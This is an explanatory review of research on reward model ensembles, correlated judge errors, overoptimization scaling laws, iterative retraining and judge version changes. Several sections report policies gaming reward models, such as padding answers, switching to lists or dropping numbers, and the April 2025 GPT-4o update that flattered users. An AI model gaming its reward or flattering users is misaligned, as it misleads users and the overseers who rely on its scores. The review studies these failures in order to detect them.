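If five reward models each have error variance s² and their errors are independent, averaging their scores reduces the variance to 0.2s². If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls only to s² × (0.9 + 0.1/5) = 0.92s², so the typical error is about 4% smaller than a single model's. Adding more models at that correlation can't bring the variance below 0.9s². In general, averaging K models with error correlation ρ reduces variance as much as averaging K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, which here is 5/4.6, or about 1.09.

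Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that disagreement among the five scores, measured as their variance around their own average, has an expected value of s² × (1 − ρ) × (K − 1)/K, here 0.08s². This is the part of the error that averaging removes, and the other 0.92s² stays in the average. They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every member gives longer answers two extra points, the scores are the same as they would be if longer answers deserved those points.

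Researchers have measured correlations well below 0.9 in several panels of judges, but even correlations this low make most members redundant. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

Results are similar for LLM judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they were worth about 2 to 2.5 independent votes. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check labels for online shopping data, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had correlations of 0.53 within a model family and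 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 for two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Mixing families therefore helps, but it may help less in future, because Goel and colleagues found that more capable models share more of their mistakes.

When judges' errors are correlated, a more sophisticated rule for combining their scores also helps little. Afrin and Shihab had a small model, which was usually wrong, write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five judges scored the answers. Choosing by mean score picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than single judges did on average, although 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. None of the five other rules they tried did clearly better than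 the mean.

### What a different pretraining seed changes

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google measured how much of the shared error comes from the base model. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of web text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks were scoring summaries of Reddit posts, scoring responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and scoring whether a summary is factually consistent with its source.

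The table shows how often two reward models picked the same summary from 2 candidates, as in an ordinary comparison, and from 64. Models choosing at random would agree 50% of the time with 2 candidates and 1.6% of the time with 64.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Same base, 2 candidates | Different pretraining seed, 2 candidates | Same base, 64 candidates | Different pretraining seed, 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
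| 220 million | 65.8% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 69.3% | 89% | 78% | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% | 86% | 78% | 43% | 26% |

Fine-tuning the same base model again with another seed changed 10% to 14% of verdicts. This is a noise floor for the whole reward model, which the experiment with ten score layers on one frozen model couldn't provide. Using a base model pretrained with another seed changed 19% to 22% of verdicts, even though the architecture, the source of the pretraining text and the preference data stayed the same. Replacing a base model with a larger or newer one changes much more than the seed.

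Larger reward models were more accurate but no more consistent with each other. On summaries, agreement between reward models trained from the same base model fell as size grew. On the helpfulness data, it fell from 88.5% to 86.0%, while agreement between models with different pretraining seeds rose slightly, from 80.5% to 81.2%. The researchers used one learning rate for all three sizes on these tasks, which may have made the larger models' training noisier, and their largest model, at 3 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Still, they measured agreement directly at several sizes and found no sign that retraining gives more repeatable results in larger models.

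Eisenstein and colleagues say their reward models agree on familiar data but disagree on unfamiliar answers. Their evidence for agreement on familiar data is that the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below one point on summaries and helpfulness. But equally accurate models can still disagree often, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

There is better evidence that disagreement grows during policy training. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the policy and had the reward models rank them. The average rank correlation between reward models fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was also much lower between models with different pretraining seeds. Both results are expected if the reward models are underspecified.

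The pretraining seed also affects how highly one reward model scores another's choices. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The gain was 89% as large when measured by reward models fine-tuned from the same base, and 76% as large when measured by those with a different pretraining seed. A second reward model on the same base would therefore make the selected summaries look better than they are.

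Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds. A larger reward model scored the best-of-64 summaries higher than summaries from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter model selected them. This rose to 87.3% when the selection used the mean score of five models with the same base, and to 90.0% when the five had different pretraining seeds.

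### Errors that every member shared

Combining reward models with different pretraining seeds didn't prevent every error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against an ensemble of five such models, and separately against each member, then looked for changes in the answers.

On the helpfulness data, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half for the ensemble and for three of its members. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and people had rejected them about as often as they preferred them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original. On the factual-consistency task, summaries became short and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

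In the Reddit data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more. Every model in the ensemble apparently learned this tendency and applied it to summaries far longer than any in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions near the training data but underestimate it far from that data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The list habit is harder to explain this way, since the labels didn't favour lists.

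### Why an earlier test looked more favourable

Two months before *Helping or Herding?*, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N selection. Their reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and all five members of an ensemble came from the same pretrained model. The policy wrote up to 12,500 answers per prompt. When the ensemble used the minimum score or a variance penalty, the quality of the selected answer never fell as the number of candidates grew. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when the researchers had reversed a quarter of the training labels. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization.

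The two studies define true quality differently. Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters both to label the training pairs and to judge the final answers. If the gold model overrates long answers, the smaller models learn to do the same, and the long answers they favour score well on the test. The reversed labels don't reproduce this kind of error, because the researchers reversed them at random, whereas people's mistakes are often biased in one direction.

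Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and had PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen that data, judge the results. PaLM 2 detected more overoptimization than their own larger reward model did, probably because the reward model had trained on the same data as the ensembles and shared some of their errors. They found the lists by inspecting the answers themselves.

The results are therefore compatible. Coste and colleagues show that an ensemble can remove errors that vary between fine-tuning runs, and that these errors matter when a policy searches through thousands of answers. Their test could not detect errors that the reward models shared with the gold model. These errors stand in for the ones that reward models learn from people.

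### Where identically trained models disagree

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked at which pairs cause the disagreement. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, shuffling the order of the data each time. For every pair, they subtracted each model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer people preferred, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of these ten margins.

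The mean margin was negative on about a quarter of the pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on these labels. Many of the labels may be wrong. When GPT-4 labelled a separate validation set, it agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest mean margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. An ensemble can therefore help find suspect labels, though GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases.

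The standard deviation was lowest for moderate margins and rose towards both extremes. Three of the paper's examples illustrate that the standard deviation is a poor guide to which verdicts would change.

| Request | Mean margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with a running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

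The ten models' margins vary most for the singer's address, but their mean is more than nine standard deviations from zero, so all ten models must score the refusal higher. The margins vary least for the running routine, where both replies ask what kind of running or program the person wants. Their mean there is so close to zero that the models must be split over which reply is better. A developer can find which verdicts depend on the seed by counting the models' votes or dividing the mean margin by its standard deviation.

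Banerjee and colleagues' ten score layers on Gemma-2B-IT also gave varying margins. These differences must come mainly from the layers' starting values, because all ten trained on the same batches. The layers trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate. Longer training might have brought them closer, since a score layer on a frozen model may have a single best solution.

Such noise can still help train a policy. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2 against the average of the ten scores with an ordinary KL penalty, and another 80 with a penalty that was stronger where the scores varied more. A separate, larger reward model rated 29% of the first group and 5% of the second below the starting model. The average rating was about the same in both groups, so the second penalty helped by making training more repeatable.

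### Do better or larger base models give better warnings?

*RewardUQ* compares how well four methods estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Three are ensembles: 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, and 20 random dropout patterns applied to an implicit reward. The fourth trains one score layer and uses the training data to calculate how uncertain that layer's weights are.

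Each method started from two families of models, Qwen3 and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on it. Qwen3 is a general-purpose family, and the models used had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers had already trained them on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers tested the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because of the cost.

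Every method gives each answer a range of plausible scores. A verdict counts as confident if the ranges of the two answers don't overlap. The paper then rewards confident correct verdicts and penalises confident errors:

score = C / (W + 0.2 × (1 − W)) − E / ((1 − W) + 0.2 × W).

W is the accuracy, C is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and E is the share on which it is confident and wrong. If W is 80%, C is 50% and E is 5%, the score is 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46. Raising E to 10% lowers the score to 0.32.

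The starting model and its size mattered more than the method, and no method was best everywhere. The two methods that freeze the language model gained most from starting with a Skywork model, because they depend entirely on its features. But a shared Skywork start makes an ensemble less useful for checking a standard. Every member inherits what the Skywork model learned from its 26 million pairs, so agreement among them can't show whether it learned the wrong thing.

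Scores rose with model size, but the gains shrank. The paper attributes this to larger models being more overconfident, but the evidence is mixed. Confident errors became less common as models grew, though this decline was slower than the rise in confident correct verdicts. Accuracy also levelled off in some settings, which alone would slow the rise in scores. Only the two methods with a frozen language model, which started from general-purpose Qwen3, used models with more than 8 billion parameters.

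The amount of disagreement also depends partly on design choices. The training loss for the 20 small networks can include a term that keeps each one close to its random starting point, so that they stay different from one another. The researchers also choose how many standard deviations wide the ranges are. If two ensembles were built with different settings, a smaller raw spread in one doesn't show that it is more certain.

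*RewardUQ* trained no policies and tested on a fixed benchmark, so it can't show whether a method would detect when a policy starts to write answers unlike the training data, which is when developers most need a warning.

### Disagreement as an alarm for drift

A developer can use an ensemble to help detect drift between two versions of a reward model by comparing members across versions. The noise floor is how often several copies trained with the old recipe disagree with one another, which would be on about 14% of pairs for Eisenstein and colleagues' largest summary models.

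To detect changed verdicts, the developer has to keep the old ensemble's members and run both ensembles on the same pairs. Measuring disagreement within the new ensemble isn't enough, because its members may well all change together if they share a new base model. For example, if all five old members prefer answer B and all five new ones prefer answer A, the verdict has reversed even though each ensemble is unanimous.

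Disagreement can also be a warning sign while a policy trains against a fixed ensemble. The policy may have moved to answers that the standard doesn't clearly cover, even though the standard itself hasn't drifted. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the mean score of reward models trained on partly reversed labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. A sharp rise is a good reason to stop and collect new labels.

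The absence of a rise is much less informative. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and using it to choose which pairs people should label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected the cause was that the members shared one pretrained model, and the later experiments with pretraining seeds support that explanation.

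Five reward models fine-tuned from Gemma would probably all inherit its leaning towards words such as "love", so comparing them with one another probably wouldn't expose it. The same applies to five models fine-tuned from Llama, which leans towards "freedom". Using different pretraining seeds might not expose such a leaning either, if it comes from the pretraining text. An ensemble with members from both families could reveal the difference, but it couldn't show which family is closer to what people want.

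An ensemble of reward models needs a check from outside it. For mathematics, a program can compare the answer with the known solution. Open-ended questions are harder to check. Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families as outside checks, and the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Where the better answer depends on taste or values, the developer needs new judgments from people.

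## What happens when a policy is trained on the reward model and the reward model is then retrained?

A policy trained against a reward model improves for a while and then gets worse, even as its scores from the reward model keep rising. Larger reward models delay the decline, and so does retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Researchers have measured both effects, but nearly always by comparing each reward model with a trusted reference judge, and rarely by comparing a new reward model with the one it replaced.

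### A formula for overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality rises and falls as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 90,000 pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

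They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) under the best-of-N formula and at log d = α/β − 1 under the reinforcement learning formula. The table uses invented coefficients to show what happens when β falls by a fifth.

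| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.16 | 9.8 | 1.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.32 | 70 | 2.68 |

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the first peak comes at about 1,400 candidates per prompt and the second at about 47,000. KL values for best-of-N and reinforcement learning aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves a policy much further for the same amount of optimization.

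In the real experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew for both methods. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so the larger proxies' advantage came almost entirely from a later and higher peak. For best-of-N, α also changed smoothly with size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

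They link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. When a proxy's scores contain random noise, some of the optimization goes into picking answers that scored well by luck. This lowers α, which slows the gains but can't reverse them. The decline, which depends on β, probably comes from answers unlike the training data, where a learned preference, such as one for longer answers, may no longer predict quality.

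If an old reward model and a larger successor differ mainly in β, they will look similar on answers from the starting policy but diverge on answers from a heavily trained one. A test set containing only answers from the starting policy would miss most of the difference.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training on the reward model, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, and its effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Their experiments don't capture any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

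### How far more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and it contains no information about the rest. The best of m such draws is expected to beat the average by at most σ√(2 log m). So whatever the training method,

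gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. With σ = p = 1 and K large enough not to constrain the result, the limit is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. The formula also implies that K, the KL budget, should grow only with the logarithm of M. Ten times as much data justifies raising K by about 2.3, and raising it further risks overoptimization.

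The simplified model accounts only crudely, through p, for how real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones, but experiments supported the shape it predicted. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over the plain logarithm. The researchers selected from 8,192 ready-made answers per prompt, or reweighted them, and trained no policies. The result may therefore not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the policy can write answers that the original model almost never would.

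### Larger judges in real training

In 2025, NVIDIA engineers built reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters from Qwen2.5 chat models and used them to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model also broke down early. Stabilizing techniques, such as squeezing the rewards into a fixed range, extended the usable training from 350 steps to 950. Training against the 72-billion-parameter model required none of them. The two reward models scored within about three points of each other on RewardBench, a fixed test (92.0% and 95.2%), but training against them turned out very differently.

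*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* covers judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in creative writing, where no program can check the answer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, acted as the gold judge and labelled story pairs for the smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first. Policies then repeatedly wrote two stories per prompt and trained on the judge's choice between them.

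Policies trained with larger judges were generally better, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. The researchers rated policies by Elo, a chess rating system based on wins and losses, with the gold judge deciding each match. With verdict-only judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 when the judge was the same size, 1549 when it had 8 billion parameters and 1719 when it had 14 billion. The pattern was less regular with reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly higher policy rating (1507) than the 14-billion-parameter one (1451).

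Accuracy was a poor guide to which kind of judge to use. The reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often than the verdict-only judges at every size. But the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, though the advantage was statistically clear in only five.

The same thing happened with two versions of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy, as scored by the gold judge. A developer who always switched to the more accurate version would have made the policy worse by that measure.

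That view may be skewed, because the gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family and may share the verdict-only judges' preferences. A different, much larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the verdict-only side 42 times, which is no better than chance. In one of the matched comparisons, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge began with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results.

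### Why accuracy falls as the policy improves

Meta's work on its Llama 2 chat models is a well-documented early case of repeated retraining. The company collected human comparisons in weekly batches, eventually more than 1.4 million, and trained better reward models as the collection grew. It used these reward models to train five successive versions of the chat model. Meta collected new comparisons before each version because, according to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly if it isn't trained on comparisons of the latest model's answers.

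A reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, even if the reward model itself stays the same. For example, it may have learned to favour length because longer answers were usually more complete. Once all the policy's answers are complete, any further length is padding, and the reward model will pick the worse answer more often.

Accuracy can also fall because the comparisons get harder. Meta's annotators marked how much better the preferred answer was. The helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs in which one answer was "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". On a test set split evenly between these two groups, its accuracy would be 67.7%. If a better policy wrote answers so similar in quality that only a fifth of the pairs were clear, accuracy would fall to 59.9%, even if the reward model hadn't changed and the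 answers were of familiar kinds. A fall in accuracy from one batch to the next therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward model has drifted.

Retraining changes the reward model's judgments, and developers have some control over how much. Meta kept all its earlier comparisons in the training data and added public datasets. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same practice a generation later, with a filter to remove pairs of similar answers. Keeping old comparisons limits how much the judgments change, since the new reward model must fit them too, but only where the answers in a pair clearly differ in quality. On the near ties, two successive reward models could each be right 54.7% of the time and still disagree on as many as 90.6% of pairs.

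Some researchers adapt the reward model without collecting new human labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains it on the policy's own outputs and then trains the policy again. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adjusts it after every pass of policy training and reports that this makes the policy improve faster. These methods make the reward model better suited to the policy's new answers. But since nobody labels those answers, a gradual change in how the reward model judges them would be easy to miss.

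Meta checked the chat models by scoring them with a second, more general reward model trained on varied public data, and saw no sign that the two reward models were diverging. It also had both the new and previous versions write answers for the next round of annotation, so annotators could compare them directly at no extra cost. Such checks were needed because new versions didn't improve at everything. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. It had trained only on answers from the version before it, and bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

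### Four rounds of retraining

The formula by Gao and colleagues gives a prediction for repeated retraining. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

d × (α − β × log d + β × log k).

So retraining adds β × d × log k. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, and a policy that goes as far as the one-round peak, the gain is 1.79 with one round, 3.04 with two, 3.76 with three and 4.28 with four. Each extra round adds less than the one before. The formula also implies that larger reward models, which have a smaller β, benefit less from retraining over the same distance. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction and expected it to fail once the rounds became very short.

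Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment, again using a gold reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the trained reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

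Anyone who runs such a loop has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared three sets of options.

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward function | Latest reward model; mean or minimum score of all so far; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with the small reward models |
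| Policy | Start from the original model; from the last round's policy; from a blend | Starting from the original was most reliable |

Overoptimization decreased over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended up below where it started. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that KL divergence under all three ways of handling the comparisons. Most of the improvement came by the third round, as the formula's shrinking increments would suggest. A little overoptimization remained whatever the researchers tried.

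Keeping every comparison gives the fourth reward model four times as much training data as the first, and the extra data helps by itself. But reward models trained only on the latest round, with no more data than the first one had, also prevented the collapse. So fresh answers from the current policy are useful even when the dataset doesn't grow.

When the models had 70 million parameters, combining old and new reward models was no substitute for keeping the data from earlier rounds. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of the old and new models' scores worked almost as well as keeping the data by the fourth round. This suggests that larger reward models may be worth keeping after they are replaced, but the evidence comes from only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

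A better reward model did not fix a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round started from the last round's policy, the policy overoptimized in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blended policy gave steady improvement, but this also failed for the seeds that had overoptimized most. Starting each round from the original model was safest, though it limited how far training could go.

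Every reward model in the experiment started from the same base model, with a new score layer, so Wolf and colleagues tested retraining without the change of base model that often comes with it in practice. They compared the distributions of scores that the reward models and the gold model gave to the policies' answers. By this measure, the reward models came closer to the gold model, then diverged from it again when a policy had moved far from its starting point.

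### When the model judges itself

In the experiments described so far, labels from outside the loop kept correcting the reward model. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta removed most of that correction with self-rewarding language models. The model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them using a judging prompt, and trains on pairs of its best and worst answers. The updated model then writes and grades the answers in the next round. Yuan and colleagues reported that over three rounds the model got better at judging as well as at answering.

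The judge's biases can grow because the judge changes whenever the policy does. If a model slightly overrates confident answers, it will train itself to write them, and the next judge will have a stronger bias toward them. The loop includes no new human comparisons that could reveal the problem.

*CREAM* (2024) treats inconsistency between training rounds as a warning sign. The current model and the one from the previous round rank the same answers, and the method computes the correlation between the two rankings. The weaker the correlation, the less the method relies on the model's own labels in the next round of training. The experiments used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters.

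High consistency suggests that a label isn't noise, but the label can still be wrong, as with ensembles. Performance tests may not show whether the judge is stable either. In a variant of *CREAM* that used a hand-picked constant instead of the measured correlation, Llama 3's average over five tests rose from 80.9 to 81.3 between the second and third rounds, while two of the five scores fell. Changes this small and mixed could occur with a stable judge or a shifting one.

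### Can a changed judge go unnoticed in the policy?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a developer could detect a change in the reward model's standard by watching the policy instead. The study followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through training, and at intervals asked each one 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

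The models' stances formed mainly during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. This probability peaked within the first tenth of that training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, became more supportive of immigration. Each dataset contains many answers that lean the same way as the model trained on it.

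Preference training usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues tested three training methods on two standard datasets and concluded that this stage rarely realigns a model's values. But their figures include some sizeable exceptions. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and another by 0.20.

The researchers suspected that standard preference data seldom sets one value against another, since the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in style. To test this, they generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. They made one version of the dataset in which the supportive answer was always preferred and another in which it was always rejected. Direct preference optimization on the first version raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. So preference training can change a model's values if the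 data contains a clear contrast between them.

The result for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use with reward models, is more troubling for anyone hoping to monitor the reward model through the policy. PPO optimizes a reward model trained on the comparisons. The two sets of comparisons had opposite labels, yet support on immigration changed by 0.00 under one and by −0.02 under the other. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed more movement. With a strong enough penalty, a developer could reverse a reward model's standard on a topic and see almost no difference in the policy. The difference might appear only after someone loosened the penalty or trained for longer.

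Standard datasets lack contrast between values, which may also help explain why Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differ over "freedom" and "love" after preference training.

### A changed mix of rewards: GPT-4o in April 2025

A policy can also change in obvious ways when only part of the reward changes. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

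In its account of the episode, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes give higher ratings to more agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Changing only the weights on two models' scores can reverse which answer ranks higher. In an invented example, the main reward model scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while a model of user ratings scores them 0.2 and 1.0.

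| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 | Honest |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.58 | Honest |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattering |

Neither model's judgments of any pair have changed, so testing each model for drift would find nothing, but the standard that the policy learns from has changed. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so the real shift may have looked quite different, and other parts of the update may have contributed.

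Many developers combine several rewards, and the rule for combining them also affects which answers are preferred. For Llama 2, Meta used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Moving that threshold would have changed which answers won, even with both reward models frozen.

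OpenAI's usual tests did not stop the release. Offline evaluations and trials with a small share of users looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI might have caught the change before training any policy on it by using the old and new reward mixes to score a fixed set of answer pairs in which the flattering answer is worse.

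### Did anyone compare the old and new reward models directly?

*CREAM* comes closest to answering this question. It directly measures agreement between two successive versions of a model by having both rank the same answers. But each round uses new answers, so the results can't show how verdicts on one fixed set change over several rounds. The judge is also the policy itself rather than a separate reward model.

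None of the other studies reports how often an old reward model and its retrained successor pick different answers from the same fixed pairs, though several came close. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch to measure accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives the accuracy of seven successive versions of one judge. If all seven were tested on the same pairs, the versions with 79.2% and 82.3% accuracy disagreed on at least 3.1% of them and at most 38.5%. The researchers tried to reconstruct how often verdicts matched during policy training, but set the results aside because the stored records had no unique label for each prompt and answer.

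Wolf and colleagues' experiment would need the least extra work to measure how judgments change from round to round. In the runs that used the mean or minimum score, up to four successive reward models scored every answer the policy wrote, so one could count how often they ranked two answers to the same prompt differently. Scoring those same answers with the first-round reward models from the eight seeds could give a rough noise floor.

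## What changes when a judge is replaced by its next version?

A new version of a judge usually gives different scores, and often a different ranking. Some new versions mark more harshly and others more leniently, so the direction is hard to predict. Several researchers measured this in 2026 by giving two versions of an LLM judge the same material. This comparison is missing for retrained reward models.

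These results apply only partly to reward models, because most of the judges are prompted chat models rather than trained reward models. A newer version also isn't always more capable, and a change between versions may be unrelated to capability.

### The same proposals, scored twice

Zhang and Yang's version study used 348 research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions, with soundness scores from the human reviewers. Old and new versions of three open models scored the proposals with the same prompt. The table shows the change in average score, in standard deviations, and Kendall's τ between the old and new versions. It also shows τ between two runs of each version.

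| Change of judge | Average score | τ, old against new | τ on a second run (old, new) | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B to 3.6 27B | 0.33 higher | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B to 4 31B | 0.11 lower | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 | 59% |

In all three cases, the two versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself across repeated runs, so run-to-run noise alone doesn't explain the changes. For Qwen, the excess is small. Changing versions replaced 37% of its top 30%, but running the same version twice already replaced 24% to 29%, so the version change accounts for about ten percentage points.

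Gemma's average score fell only slightly, and the drop could be chance. But the new version scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did and the strongest third 0.43 higher, changes that nearly cancel in the average. They look like an improvement, because the new Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Switching made sense for a developer who wanted the best available judge, but not for one who needed new scores to be comparable with old ones.

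Switching to a different model family was usually more disruptive. The median τ across the twelve cross-family pairs of these six judges was 0.30.

### A judge that gives everything the same score

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but a developer couldn't tell that from the average. In the earlier example, a judge that gave every answer a 6 had the same average as its predecessor. Mistral's average rose, so a developer who checked nothing else would have concluded that the new judge was more lenient.

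The turnover figure is also less informative than it looks. With 93% of scores tied, at least 23 of every 30 places in the top 30% depend on the rule for ordering ties. Choosing proposals at random would produce a turnover of 70%, not far above the observed 59%. A second run of the new version replaced less than 3% of its own top 30%, but only because the tie-breaking rule was fixed. (Ties may also be why an appendix to the paper puts turnover for the three changes at 34% to 52%.)

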